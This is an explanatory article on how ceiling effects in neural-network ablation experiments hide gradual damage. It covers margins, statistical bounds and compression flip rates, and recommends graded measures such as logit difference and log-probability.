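# Ceiling effects in ablation experiments, and how harder or unfamiliar prompts reveal gradual damage

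## Ablation experiments and ceiling effects

An ablation experiment removes a part of a neural network and measures how the network's behaviour changes. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, run these experiments to find out which parts a behaviour depends on. A ceiling effect is the loss of information when scores are at or near the top of their scale. Ablation experiments are prone to it because researchers often choose to explain behaviours that the network performs reliably. Suppose a network answers every test question correctly, and still does so after a researcher removes one of its parts. The score would be the same whether the part contributed nothing or contributed something the network could do without on those questions.

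### From prompt to answer

Most such experiments today concern transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the network's computation as a set of running sums, a description that suits ablation well. The network converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts the sum at that token's position in the text. Each layer computes something from the current sums and adds its result to them. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

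After the last layer, the network multiplies the sum at the final position by a matrix to get one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, the raw scores that the network then turns into probabilities. The token with the highest logit is the network's answer. The margin is the correct token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the answer is correct whenever the margin is above zero, however small it is.

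Layers come in two kinds. In an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) a bank of neurons works on each position separately. An attention layer moves information between positions, and it does so through several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, forms a weighted average of the information there, and adds the outcome to the sum at the current position. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the heads of one layer are independent of each other. With twelve heads, the layer's output is

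W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + W₁₂r₁₂,

where r₁ is the result of head 1 and W₁ is that head's own output matrix. A researcher can delete one term of this sum and leave the other eleven exactly as they were. Anything that one can remove on its own in this manner is a component: a head, a whole layer, a single neuron, or a learned feature, meaning a direction in the network's internal vectors that corresponds to some recognisable content.

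### One ablation, step by step

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used a copying task simple enough to follow by hand. Each prompt consists of four different words, a full stop and the first three words again, so "river chair music stone . river chair music" should be followed by "stone". Huang drew the words at random from a pool of common English ones, so only the earlier part of the prompt indicates the right answer. Huang ran 200 such prompts through GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, or 144 in total.

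A transformer can solve this task with two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of the first "D" now records that "C" came before it. At the second "C", the later head attends mostly to positions that record a preceding "C". It therefore attends to the first "D" and adds a vector that raises the logit of "D". Elhage and colleagues named the later head an induction head, and found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

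To ablate one head in GPT-2 small, a researcher proceeds as follows.

1. Run the intact network on all the prompts and record how many answers are correct. This score is the baseline. In Huang's experiment it was 99.5 percent, or 199 prompts out of 200.
2. Run the network again and interrupt it in the layer that contains the chosen head. At each position the twelve heads have each produced 64 numbers, and the program has laid them side by side in a row of 768. Overwrite the 64 numbers of the chosen head with zeros.
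3. Let the computation continue. The output matrix turns the row into an update of the running sum, now without that head's term, and every later layer works from the altered sum.
4. Record the new answers and logits and compare them with those of the intact network.
5. Restore the head and go on to the next one.

Step 2 must zero the head's numbers before the output matrix mixes the twelve heads together. A programmer can easily zero 64 numbers of the layer's finished output instead, which removes part of every head's contribution rather than all of one head's. Huang found this error while auditing an existing program and compared its results with those of the correct procedure. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and the five heads that mattered most by one method included none of the top five by the other. Results were similar for DistilGPT2,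 a smaller model. Huang's code includes a few automatic tests for this mistake. They check that the intervention zeros the requested head's numbers and no others, and that switching it off restores the original output exactly.

Ablation commonly replaces a component's output in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled than zero ablation because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define it using a prompt drawn at random from the same task, while Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to write a prompt that differs from the original in one chosen respect.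 In the copying task, that prompt could be the same list with "paper" in place of "stone", so that the ablation would disturb only what the head contributes about the identity of the fourth word. The choice of replacement can considerably change the size of the measured effect.

### What an ablation is meant to show

According to Li and Janson, the purpose of an ablation is to find out how well a network could have done on a task without a given component. The component's measured importance is the difference between the network's intact and ablated performance. A drop in performance is evidence that the network needs the component for the task.

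That evidence covers only the kind of prompts in the experiment, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. A head that matters for copying lists of common words may play no part in copying telephone numbers. A drop in performance also doesn't show what the component does. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The network's internal vectors at that point reflect that the sentence is in English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component that carries any of this information can spoil the answer.

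Researchers usually run ablations to find a circuit, the set of connected components that carries out one behaviour. The pair of heads that copies "D" would be a small circuit. To test a proposed circuit, they ablate everything outside it and check that the behaviour survives. Passing this test shows that the set is sufficient, but it may still include components that the behaviour doesn't need. Heimersheim and Nanda note that in much of the literature, researchers don't claim to have found the smallest sufficient set. Li and Janson make sparsity part of their definition, so they look for a circuit with few connections. In a distributed circuit, many components each supply part of the result, so the interesting information is how much the damage differs from one ablation to the next.

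Accuracy is a poor measure of differences of degree. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that when many components contribute to an answer, an all-or-nothing metric can make a substantial contributor look unimportant, because removing it alone does not make the answer wrong.

### Ceiling and floor effects

The closest precursor to network ablation is an experiment on rats that the psychologist Karl Lashley published in 1929. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* recounts how he trained large numbers of rats on mazes, removed varying amounts of brain tissue and counted their errors. His results covered six degrees of ablation and three levels of maze difficulty. On the whole, the location of the damage made little difference, but its size and the difficulty of the maze made a large difference. An experiment with a single easy maze could not have shown the effect of difficulty.

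Psychologists call the problem of the easy maze a ceiling effect. It occurs when a test is so easy that many people get the maximum score. A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that nearly everyone scores zero or, on a multiple-choice test, does no better than guessing. In memory research, according to the review *Measuring forgetting*, both effects can make people appear to forget less than they do, and both shrink the measured differences between individuals. Suppose someone who could recall 30 words takes a test with only 15. If they can still recall 15 a week later, they have lost half of the memory but their score is unchanged.

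An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence of an unchanged ability. *The assessment of executive function abilities in healthy and neurodegenerative aging*, a literature review, cautions that finding no effect of age on a particular test of mental control does not show that the underlying ability is intact. Average accuracy on one of the tasks it covers was 97.8 percent. Ceiling effects can also begin below the maximum score. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, which deals with a 66-point scale of arm movement, distinguishes a hard ceiling from a soft one. The hard ceiling is the maximum itself, and a patient who scores 66 may still have impairments that the scale does not detect. The soft ceiling is the bunching of scores near the maximum.

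In studies of brain-damaged patients, ceiling effects can create false deficits as well as hide real ones. Neuropsychologists have long debated whether brain damage can impair a person's knowledge of living things while sparing knowledge of manufactured objects. Judging a patient's score requires comparison with healthy controls who score below ceiling. *Categories, Controls and Ceilings* (*Cortex*, 2005) cites a review that found no study with such controls, and warns that the usual comparisons produce both false and missed deficits. Suppose pictures of animals are harder to name than pictures of tools, but healthy people name all of both. Their perfect scores hide the difference in difficulty, so a patient with a general weakness, who has more trouble with the harder pictures, seems to have lost knowledge of animals in particular. One remedy is a test with graded difficulty. On such a test,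 *Categories, Controls and Ceilings* reports, patients with Alzheimer's disease named 25 percent of the pictures and healthy controls 75 percent, so both groups could have scored higher or lower.

In a network experiment, the intact network corresponds to the healthy control and the ablated network to the patient. In Huang's study, GPT-2 small scored 99.5 percent on copying and 0.0 percent on short additions, which served as a comparison task. No ablation can lower a score of zero. Near the ceiling, a severe loss would still lower the score, but a moderate one can leave every answer unchanged. Unlike a clinician, who sees only the patient's answers, the researcher can also inspect the logits behind each answer.

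### Validation prompts and out-of-distribution prompts

Whether an experiment runs into the ceiling depends on its prompts. Researchers hold validation prompts back from training but draw them from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution prompts come from a different distribution. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this right by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give the same result on all the training and validation sentences. They give different results on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the main-clause rule puts "does" at the front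 and the other rule puts "doesn't". Sentences like this one are out of distribution, and a perfect validation score does not show how a network will handle them.

The boundary is this sharp only when researchers control the training data. A large language model's training text covers almost everything, so researchers can rarely be certain that a prompt lies outside it. For such a model, "out-of-distribution" prompts are usually ones that differ from those used to find the circuit, and "validation prompts" are new examples of the same kind. For example, if researchers found a copying circuit using lists of four common words, lists of ten words or of invented words would count as out-of-distribution. Those lists might also be harder for the network, but unfamiliar prompts are not necessarily harder.

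Li and colleagues trained 79 of their question-forming networks, which differed essentially only in their random starting values and the order of the training examples. All 79 reached 100 percent on the validation sentences. In 59 of them, they found at least one head that, just before the network produced the question, placed more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80 percent of the validation sentences. Such heads are obvious candidates for part of the circuit. Li and colleagues ablated them in two ways, by substituting the head's average attention pattern and by spreading its attention evenly over all permitted positions. They applied each method both to all of a network's candidate heads together and to one head at a time. All 59 networks still scored 100 percent on the validation sentences after every ablation, which alone would have supported only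 the conclusion that they can handle familiar sentences without these heads. On the out-of-distribution sentences, the average score changed by less than one percentage point, which suggests the stronger conclusion that the heads contribute little to the choice of auxiliary.

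## Why perfect accuracy cannot rank ablations

Accuracy is the share of prompts with a margin above zero, where the margin is the correct word's logit minus that of its strongest competitor. An ablation changes accuracy only if it moves some margin across zero. Suppose that on one copying prompt the correct word has a logit of 14 and its strongest competitor a logit of 9, so the margin is 5. Removing one head lowers the first logit to 12 and raises the second to 10. The margin falls to 2, but the network still answers correctly. Removing another head changes neither logit, so the network also answers correctly, and the two heads get the same score on this prompt.

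### How accuracy depends on margins

Suppose an ablation lowers the margin by the same amount d on every prompt. A prompt with margin m now has margin m − d, and its answer stays correct if m is greater than d. The only answers that change are those on prompts whose margin lay between 0 and d, so

loss of accuracy = share of prompts with 0 < m ≤ d.

For small d, this share is roughly d times the density of margins at zero, which is the proportion of prompts per logit near zero. If 2 percent of the prompts have margins between 0 and 0.1, the density there is 0.2 per logit, and an ablation that lowers margins by 0.05 logits reduces accuracy by about one percentage point. If no prompt has a margin between 0 and 2, any ablation that lowers margins by less than 2 logits leaves accuracy unchanged.

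The sensitivity of the experiment thus depends on the intact network and the prompts, and a researcher can check it before ablating anything. High accuracy alone doesn't show how sensitive the experiment is, because a network could score 100 percent with most of its margins just above zero, and even a slight loss would then produce many errors. But when a network performs a task reliably, few of its margins usually lie near zero. A moderate loss could therefore have gone unnoticed in the accuracy scores of Huang's copying experiment.

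### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, a network's margins on a set of validation prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 6 logits and a standard deviation of 1.5, so zero lies four standard deviations below the mean. Three ablations lower every margin by 0, 1 and 2 logits, respectively.

| Margin lost | Mean margin left | Expected accuracy | Chance of no error on 200 prompts |
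|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 6 | 99.997% | 99% |
| 1 logit | 5 | 99.96% | 92% |
| 2 logits | 4 | 99.6% | 46% |

The last column is the expected accuracy raised to the power of 200. The third ablation removes a third of the average margin, yet it causes fewer than one error per 200 prompts on average, and none about 46 percent of the time. If the model still answers a prompt correctly after a loss of 2 logits, it also does so after a loss of 1. So whenever accuracy is perfect under the third ablation, it is also perfect under the other two, and all three tie.

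More prompts would help, but slowly. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, a researcher would need about 780 prompts for the 2-logit ablation and about 7,000 for the 1-logit ablation. Smaller effects are impractical to detect this way because the density of margins at zero is only about 0.00009 per logit here. Ablating a component that contributes a tenth of a logit would therefore change the answer on roughly one prompt in 100,000.

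Real ablations lower the margin by different amounts on different prompts, and this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a fourth ablation lowers the margin by a normally distributed amount, independent of the original margin, with a mean of only 1 logit and a standard deviation of 2. The remaining margins then have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and accuracy falls to 97.7 percent. This ablation causes about six times as many errors as the one that lowers every margin by 2 logits, because accuracy near the ceiling depends almost entirely on the few prompts with the smallest margins. Accuracy therefore ranks the two ablations correctly by how often the damaged network fails, but incorrectly by how much each component contributes on average.

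### What a perfect score rules out

If an ablated network has a true error rate of p, its chance of answering n independent prompts correctly in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, the answer is

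p ≈ 3/n.

Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methodological guide, recommends it for trials with more than 30 patients in which nobody had the side effect. It warns that zero events do not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm and how many patients they followed.

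For 200 prompts, the bound is 1.5 percent. In the constructed example, a uniform loss of about 2.7 logits would produce that error rate. A perfect score on 200 prompts is compatible with any uniform loss up to about 2.7 logits, which is almost half of the average margin. Two ablations with perfect scores could cause different losses within this range, and either loss could be the larger one, so equal scores are not evidence of equal effects.

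The usual error bars conceal this. The textbook standard error for a proportion θ measured on n prompts is √(θ(1 − θ)/n), which is zero when θ is 1. When a model gets every question right, the confidence interval therefore shrinks to a single point and wrongly suggests certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticises this formula for benchmark scores. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), according to which averages of large samples are approximately normal. Comparing two ablations prompt by prompt doesn't help, because if both are perfect, every difference is zero and so is its standard error. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed answers, doesn't help either, because any resample of 200 correct answers is another 200 correct answers.

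The formula also does badly below the ceiling when samples are small. In simulations with 100 questions and accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, Bowyer and colleagues found that its nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead, both easy to compute. For 200 correct answers out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from 98.1 to 100 percent. The Bayesian interval runs from 98.2 to 99.99 percent if all accuracies are assumed equally likely beforehand.

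All these bounds assume independent prompts. Filling five templates with 40 different names each gives 200 prompts, but a network that answers one version of a template correctly will probably answer most of the other versions correctly too. The bound for 200 independent prompts therefore understates the true uncertainty.

### Keeping only the prompts that the network gets right

A researcher may run ablations only on prompts that the intact network answers correctly, because a wrong answer is not an instance of the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to explain. This sets the baseline accuracy to 100 percent, whether the network originally solved 99 percent of the prompts or 60 percent, so no ablation can raise the score. A component that interferes with the task therefore looks the same as a component that does nothing.

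This kind of filter also makes random changes look like damage. If an ablation shifts margins up and down at random, with no effect on average, some correct answers become wrong and some wrong answers become correct. On the full set of prompts, these changes partly or wholly cancel. Accuracy falls on the filtered set because it has no wrong answers that could become correct.

Stricter filters remove the prompts on which a small loss would change the model's answer. If a researcher keeps only prompts on which the correct token has a probability of at least 90 percent, no competitor can have more than 10 percent. The margin between the correct token and a competitor is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 logits. Any ablation that reduces the margin by less than that on every prompt will leave accuracy at exactly 100 percent, no matter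 how many prompts of the same kind are added.

### Apparent interactions

Suppose a prompt has a margin of 3 logits, and heads A and B each contribute 2 of them. Removing either head leaves a margin of 1, so the answer is still correct. Removing both leaves a margin of −1, so the answer is wrong. Each head contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present, and the two losses simply add up. Someone looking only at accuracy could wrongly conclude that A and B back each other up, because the answer changes only when both are removed.

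In the constructed example, each of two ablations subtracts 2 logits and lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points when applied alone. Together they subtract 4 logits and lower accuracy to 90.9 percent, a drop more than ten times the sum of the separate drops. On 200 prompts, a researcher would expect fewer than one error from each ablation alone and about 18 from both together.

Psychologists have long known this problem from studies of memory. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with people who learn a list of words either well or poorly and take a recall test after a short or a long delay. In this illustration, the longer delay reduces underlying memory strength by the same amount in both groups, but it lowers the recall rate by 0.16 in the group that learned well and by 0.30 in the other. The difference comes from the curve that relates memory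 strength to the probability of recall. Someone who looked only at the recall rates could wrongly conclude that good learning slows forgetting. In an ablation experiment, margin corresponds to memory strength and accuracy to the recall rate.

The same illustration applies to different kinds of prompts. If a network has larger margins on one kind than on another, an ablation that reduces both margins equally will cause more errors on the kind with smaller margins, and the component will look specialised for that kind. Perfect control scores can create false deficits in the same way in studies of brain-damaged patients.

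Some apparent interactions disappear when a researcher converts the scores to a different scale. *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling*, a paper on statistical models of memory, calls these removable interactions and discusses the probit scale, which expresses a proportion as a number of standard deviations. The paper notes that a step from 0.85 to 0.95 is larger on this scale than a step from 0.55 to 0.65. In the constructed example, the expected accuracies of the intact network, the network with one ablation and the network with both ablations become 4.00, 2.67 and 1.33, so the steps are equal and the interaction disappears. The conversion works here because the margins are normal with a constant spread, which a researcher cannot assume in general. It fails at the ceiling because an observed score of 100 percent corresponds to infinity on the probit scale.

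Other interactions are real on any scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the example of a gene-environment interaction in which a gene increases a trait in one environment and decreases it in another. No rescaling that preserves the order of the values can remove this reversal. The equivalent in a network would be a head whose removal lowers accuracy when a second head is present and raises it when the second head is absent.

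Genuine redundancy is harder to recognise. Suppose removing either of two heads loses no logits, because the other compensates, but removing both loses 4. The expected accuracy is 99.997 percent after each single ablation and 90.9 percent after both. If the heads were not redundant and removing each lost 2 logits, those figures would be 99.6 and 90.9 percent. On 200 prompts, the two cases can easily produce identical results.

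The distortion reverses at the lower end of the scale. In the same example, an ablation that removes 8 logits leaves an accuracy of 9.1 percent. A second ablation of the same size can lower accuracy by at most another 9.1 percentage points, so the two appear to damage the same thing.

### Evidence from compressed models

Many measurements of compressed language models show answers changing while accuracy stays nearly constant. Engineers compress a model to save memory or computing time, for example by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 (quantization), or by deleting weights or whole layers. Deleting a layer is an ablation. The other methods alter the whole network slightly instead of removing one component, but they also shift the logits, so they change answers for the same reason an ablation does.

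In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues compared compressed models with their originals on standard benchmarks and counted flips, which are answers that changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 63.17 percent. One of its 4-bit versions scored 0.78 points less, but 5.65 percent of the answers flipped. An 8-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had the highest flip rate among the chat models, 13.6 percent, while its accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Dutta and colleagues also removed progressively more of the last layers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed, while accuracy changed only modestly.

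Accuracy held up because newly correct answers offset most of the newly incorrect ones. In the 4-bit version of the largest Llama 2, 5.0 percent of the originally correct answers changed, compared with 13.2 percent of the incorrect ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this difference by the top margin, their term for the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. The top margin averaged 0.76 when the original model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, and answers with a low top margin were more likely to change. If the test had been filtered to only the questions the original model answered correctly, the compressed model would have scored 95 percent, a fall of 5 points instead of 0.78.

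None of these models was near the ceiling on MMLU, where the original chat models scored 47 to 75 percent. A network that makes no mistakes has no wrong answers to turn into right ones, so the cancellation that Dutta and colleagues observed cannot hide damage to such a network. Their finding that low-margin answers change first still applies. Consistent with that finding, easier tasks had fewer flips. With the same 4-bit method, 5.7 to 10.9 percent of answers flipped on MMLU but only 3.8 to 6.7 percent on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge on which the models scored 77 to 81 percent. PIQA has two options per question instead of four, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. Dutta and colleagues treat flips as a warning that a model's behaviour has changed, though the change may or may not matter for a particular use.

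In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (October 2026), Felicio asked how many answers change for a given amount of disturbance. The study covers 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models on five collections of text. At each position, Felicio gave the original and the altered model the same preceding text and checked whether they ranked the same token first. The flip rate is the share of positions where their top tokens differed, regardless of which token was correct.

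For small disturbances, Felicio derives a version of the density rule:

flip rate ≈ ½ × density of margins at zero × average size of the shift in margin.

The formula includes a factor of one half because compression lowers margins about as often as it raises them, and only lowering a margin can change the leading token. An ablation that removes support for the correct answer mostly lowers margins, so the factor would be closer to one. In the models where Felicio measured margins precisely enough to check the formula, the typical flip rate on each text collection was between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted rate. For Gemma-3-4B, Felicio estimates a density of 0.097 per logit, so an average shift of 0.2 logits would change about 1 percent of the leading tokens. That is roughly a thousand times the density in the constructed example.

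Papers on compression seldom report shifts in margin. They more often report a divergence, a measure of the difference between the two models' output probabilities. Felicio found that the flip rate is close to one such measure, total variation, which is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. The median ratio of flip rate to total variation was 1.05, and 95 percent of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. The more common measure, KL divergence, has a less convenient relation to flips:

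flip rate ≈ κ × √KL.

The square root appears because a small shift in the logits changes the margin in proportion to the size of the shift, while KL divergence grows with the square of that size. The fitted factor κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different numbers of changed answers.

Felicio also proves that the leading token can change only if total variation at that position is at least half the difference between the top two probabilities. With a margin of 6 logits and a single serious competitor, the two probabilities are 99.75 and 0.25 percent, so almost half the probability must move before the answer changes.

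To test the relations on a new kind of text, Felicio recorded predictions before generating a collection of Python programs with eight of the 19 models. The ratio of flip rate to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 in all eight. The registered range was wide (0.76 to 1.29), so the narrow spread of the results is better evidence than their falling within it. The square-root form also held in all eight. The prediction that every compression method would stay within 5.5 percent of a shared KL curve failed in all eight, with deviations of up to 43 percent. A second registered test used three new models and real compression software. The ratio stayed within the earlier range for 37 of 38 compressed copies, although one model's median ratio on code fell to about 0.91.

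The near-constant ratio may not hold for ablations in general. According to Felicio, it depends on compression shifting the logits much as random noise would, and the shifts from layer removal, the method closest to an ablation, resemble noise less than those from most other methods. The flip rate also measures only how much a model departs from the original, not whether it gets better or worse. At the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate, one method of deleting weights lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 33.3 points, while another raised it by 4.8 points.

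## Measuring the same prompts with a graded score

The easiest way to avoid a ceiling effect is to keep the prompts and change the measure. Every run of a network produces logits, so a researcher who has saved them can replace accuracy with a graded score without repeating the experiment. In the constructed example, the average margin would distinguish the three ablations even when all of them have 100 percent accuracy.

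Damage can also be detected with far fewer prompts using a graded score than using accuracy. Suppose an ablation lowers the margin by 0.1 logits on average, and the drop varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average drop is 0.05, so the drop is two standard errors from zero. In the constructed example, a drop this small would hardly show up in accuracy, even with thousands of prompts.

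Much of the current advice on graded scores goes back to Heimersheim and Nanda and to Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). Both papers are about activation patching, the family of methods that includes resample ablation. Zhang and Nanda worked in the opposite direction from resample ablation. They started from an altered prompt on which the network no longer gave the original answer, restored part of the network to its original output, and measured how much of the answer came back.

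### The formulas

Let L(k) be the logit of token k, c the correct token and w a chosen wrong one. Let p(k) be the probability that the intact network gives to token k, and q(k) the probability after the ablation. The four usual scores are

logit difference = L(c) − L(w)

probability = p(c) = exp L(c) / Σ exp L(k)

log-probability = ln p(c) = L(c) − ln Σ exp L(k)

KL divergence = Σ p(k) ln( p(k) / q(k) ),

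where the sums run over the whole vocabulary. For the first three, the effect of an ablation is the intact network's score minus the ablated network's score. KL divergence compares the two networks directly. Because the formulas use natural logarithms, the unit of log-probability and KL divergence is the nat. A loss of 0.1 nats means that the probability has fallen by about a tenth of its previous value.

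### Logit difference

When the measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most. It is nearly a linear function of the network's final running sum, though a rescaling step just before the logits keeps it from being exactly linear. A head that always adds one logit in favour of the right answer therefore scores 1, whatever the other components contribute.

Choosing a suitable wrong answer also removes effects unrelated to the task. In indirect object identification (IOI), a task researchers often use, the network should continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". A head that raises the logits of all names equally helps the network produce a name, but not choose between Mary and John. Its contribution cancels in L(Mary) − L(John).

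The same subtraction leaves out every answer outside the pair. If an ablation lowers both names' logits by 5 and the network now answers "the", the logit difference is unchanged. The margin avoids this problem by always using the strongest competitor. But that competitor may differ between the intact and ablated networks, which makes the score less linear.

Logit difference can also rise just because the wrong answer's logit falls, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. They worry most about experiments that start from an altered prompt, where the network strongly favours the wrong answer and any damage that evens out the logits looks like an improvement. The same thing can happen in an ablation experiment on prompts that the intact network gets wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately.

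When a task has several wrong answers, the score has to combine their logits. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which covers ten classes of stated confidence, subtracts the mean logit of the nine alternatives. A mean dilutes the effect of a single strong alternative. If one of the nine gains 4.5 logits, the score falls by only 0.5. When the answer has more than one token, *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores only the first, while Huang sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens.

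### Probability, log-probability and KL divergence

The following figures are for a prompt with only two serious candidates and a margin of 6 logits. Each row removes another 2 logits.

| Margin left | Probability of correct answer | Log-probability | KL divergence from intact network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | −0.002 | 0 |
| 4 | 98.2% | −0.018 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 88.1% | −0.127 | 0.115 |
| 0 | 50.0% | −0.693 | 0.676 |
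| −2 | 11.9% | −2.127 | 2.105 |

The first 2-logit drop lowers the probability of the correct answer by less than 2 percentage points, and the third lowers it by 38. Probability therefore exaggerates effects near the threshold and compresses them elsewhere. Log-probability barely changes while the network is almost certain of the correct answer, then falls by almost one nat per logit once the network is clearly wrong. KL divergence also barely changes while the network is almost certain, because it weights each token by the intact network's probability, which is almost all on the correct answer.

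All the scores rank the ablations in the same order on this prompt, but they can disagree when averaged over several prompts. Suppose two prompts have margins of 6 and 2. Ablation A removes 3 logits from the first prompt's margin and none from the second's, and ablation B removes 1 logit from the second and none from the first. A does three times as much damage as B by average margin, but B does four times as much damage as A by average log-probability. Log-probability is still the more useful score for judging how close the network comes to failing, but it gives little information about contributions on prompts where the margin is large.

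Heimersheim and Nanda show these shapes in a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". They plotted several scores against the layer they patched. The rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15 and barely changed at other layers. Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference produced a steep rise in probability, and after that layer log-probability hardly changed. A researcher who saw only the rank might have concluded that one layer was responsible for the whole effect, when it was just the layer that pushed the answer over the threshold.

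Log-probability and probability also mix different kinds of change. They fall both when the network assigns less probability to names in general and when it shifts probability from the correct name to the other one. KL divergence needs no correct answer and reflects changes in the probability of any word in the vocabulary, so it is a reasonable measure of how much an ablation disturbs the network overall. But it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether an ablation made the answer better or worse.

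### How much the choice of measure matters

Zhang and Nanda compared probability with logit difference in GPT-2 XL, using factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at different positions in the text, and measured where this helped most. When they had substituted another landmark in the prompt, the effect at the last token of the landmark's name was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens as measured by probability, and 1.22 times as measured by logit difference. When they had instead added random noise to the name's vectors, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token seemed to matter more under probability and the middle tokens seemed to matter more under logit difference.

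Zhang and Nanda also found a floor effect in probability itself. In GPT-2 small, two heads are known to lower the correct name's logit on the IOI task. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. With substituted names, they detected both heads using logit difference or KL divergence, but only one using probability. The substitution had already reduced the probability of the original name to 0.03, so no head could reduce it by more than 0.03, and detection required a reduction of 0.027. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005, and they could detect neither head using probability but still detected both using logit difference. They therefore advise against probability and recommend logit difference.

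Even with a better measure, a single sweep can miss relevant heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that on IOI, different combinations of patching method and measure find different subsets of the known heads, and no combination finds them all.

KL divergence has a further weakness that the early guides do not discuss. It varies with the square of a small disturbance, so an ablation that changes the probabilities by about one part in ten thousand gives a KL divergence of around one part in a hundred million. Standard programs compute this number by adding and subtracting much larger ones, so rounding errors can exceed it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured these errors in circuit experiments that ablate one connection between components at a time. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative, which is mathematically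 impossible, or off by more than 10 percent. At the usual 32-bit precision, 19 percent of the scores were wrong for IOI in GPT-2 small, 46 percent for a task about years in the same model, and 59 percent for IOI in GPT-2 medium.

Almost all of these errors were in scores below about one millionth, and the 1,000 highest-scoring connections were the same as with exact arithmetic. At 32-bit precision, a researcher could therefore have found the main contributors but could not have reliably separated weak contributors from inactive ones. At 16-bit precision, only 38 percent of the top 1,000 connections in GPT-2 medium were correct. The standard advice is to set negative values to zero, but this doesn't correct the underlying error. Yang and colleagues instead compute the divergence directly from the logits with a rearranged formula, which removed nearly all the errors. *Demystifying Variance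 in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) also reports numerical problems with KL divergence. A logit difference is less vulnerable to such problems because it shrinks only in proportion to the disturbance.

### Log-probability in Huang's copying experiment

In Huang's study, GPT-2 small's copying accuracy was near the ceiling, but the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 44 percent. This graded score therefore had plenty of room to fall. It could also fall on the addition task, where accuracy was already zero but the average log-probability was −7.44 nats.

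Before ablating anything, Huang split the copying prompts into 100 for choosing heads and 100 for testing the choice. Huang then zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and recorded the average drop in log-probability on each half. The two rankings of heads had a Spearman correlation of 0.974, where 1 would mean an identical order. The ranking is therefore very unlikely to be an accident of which copying prompts Huang drew.

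Ablating each of the five heads with the largest losses on the first half caused an average loss of 0.412 nats on the second half (95 percent confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474), which reduces the probability of the correct word by about a third. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average loss was 0.029 nats, and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads, whose average loss was 0.051 nats. None of these 2,000 sets reached 0.412. All the figures are averages of single ablations, so they do not measure the effect of ablating all five heads at once.

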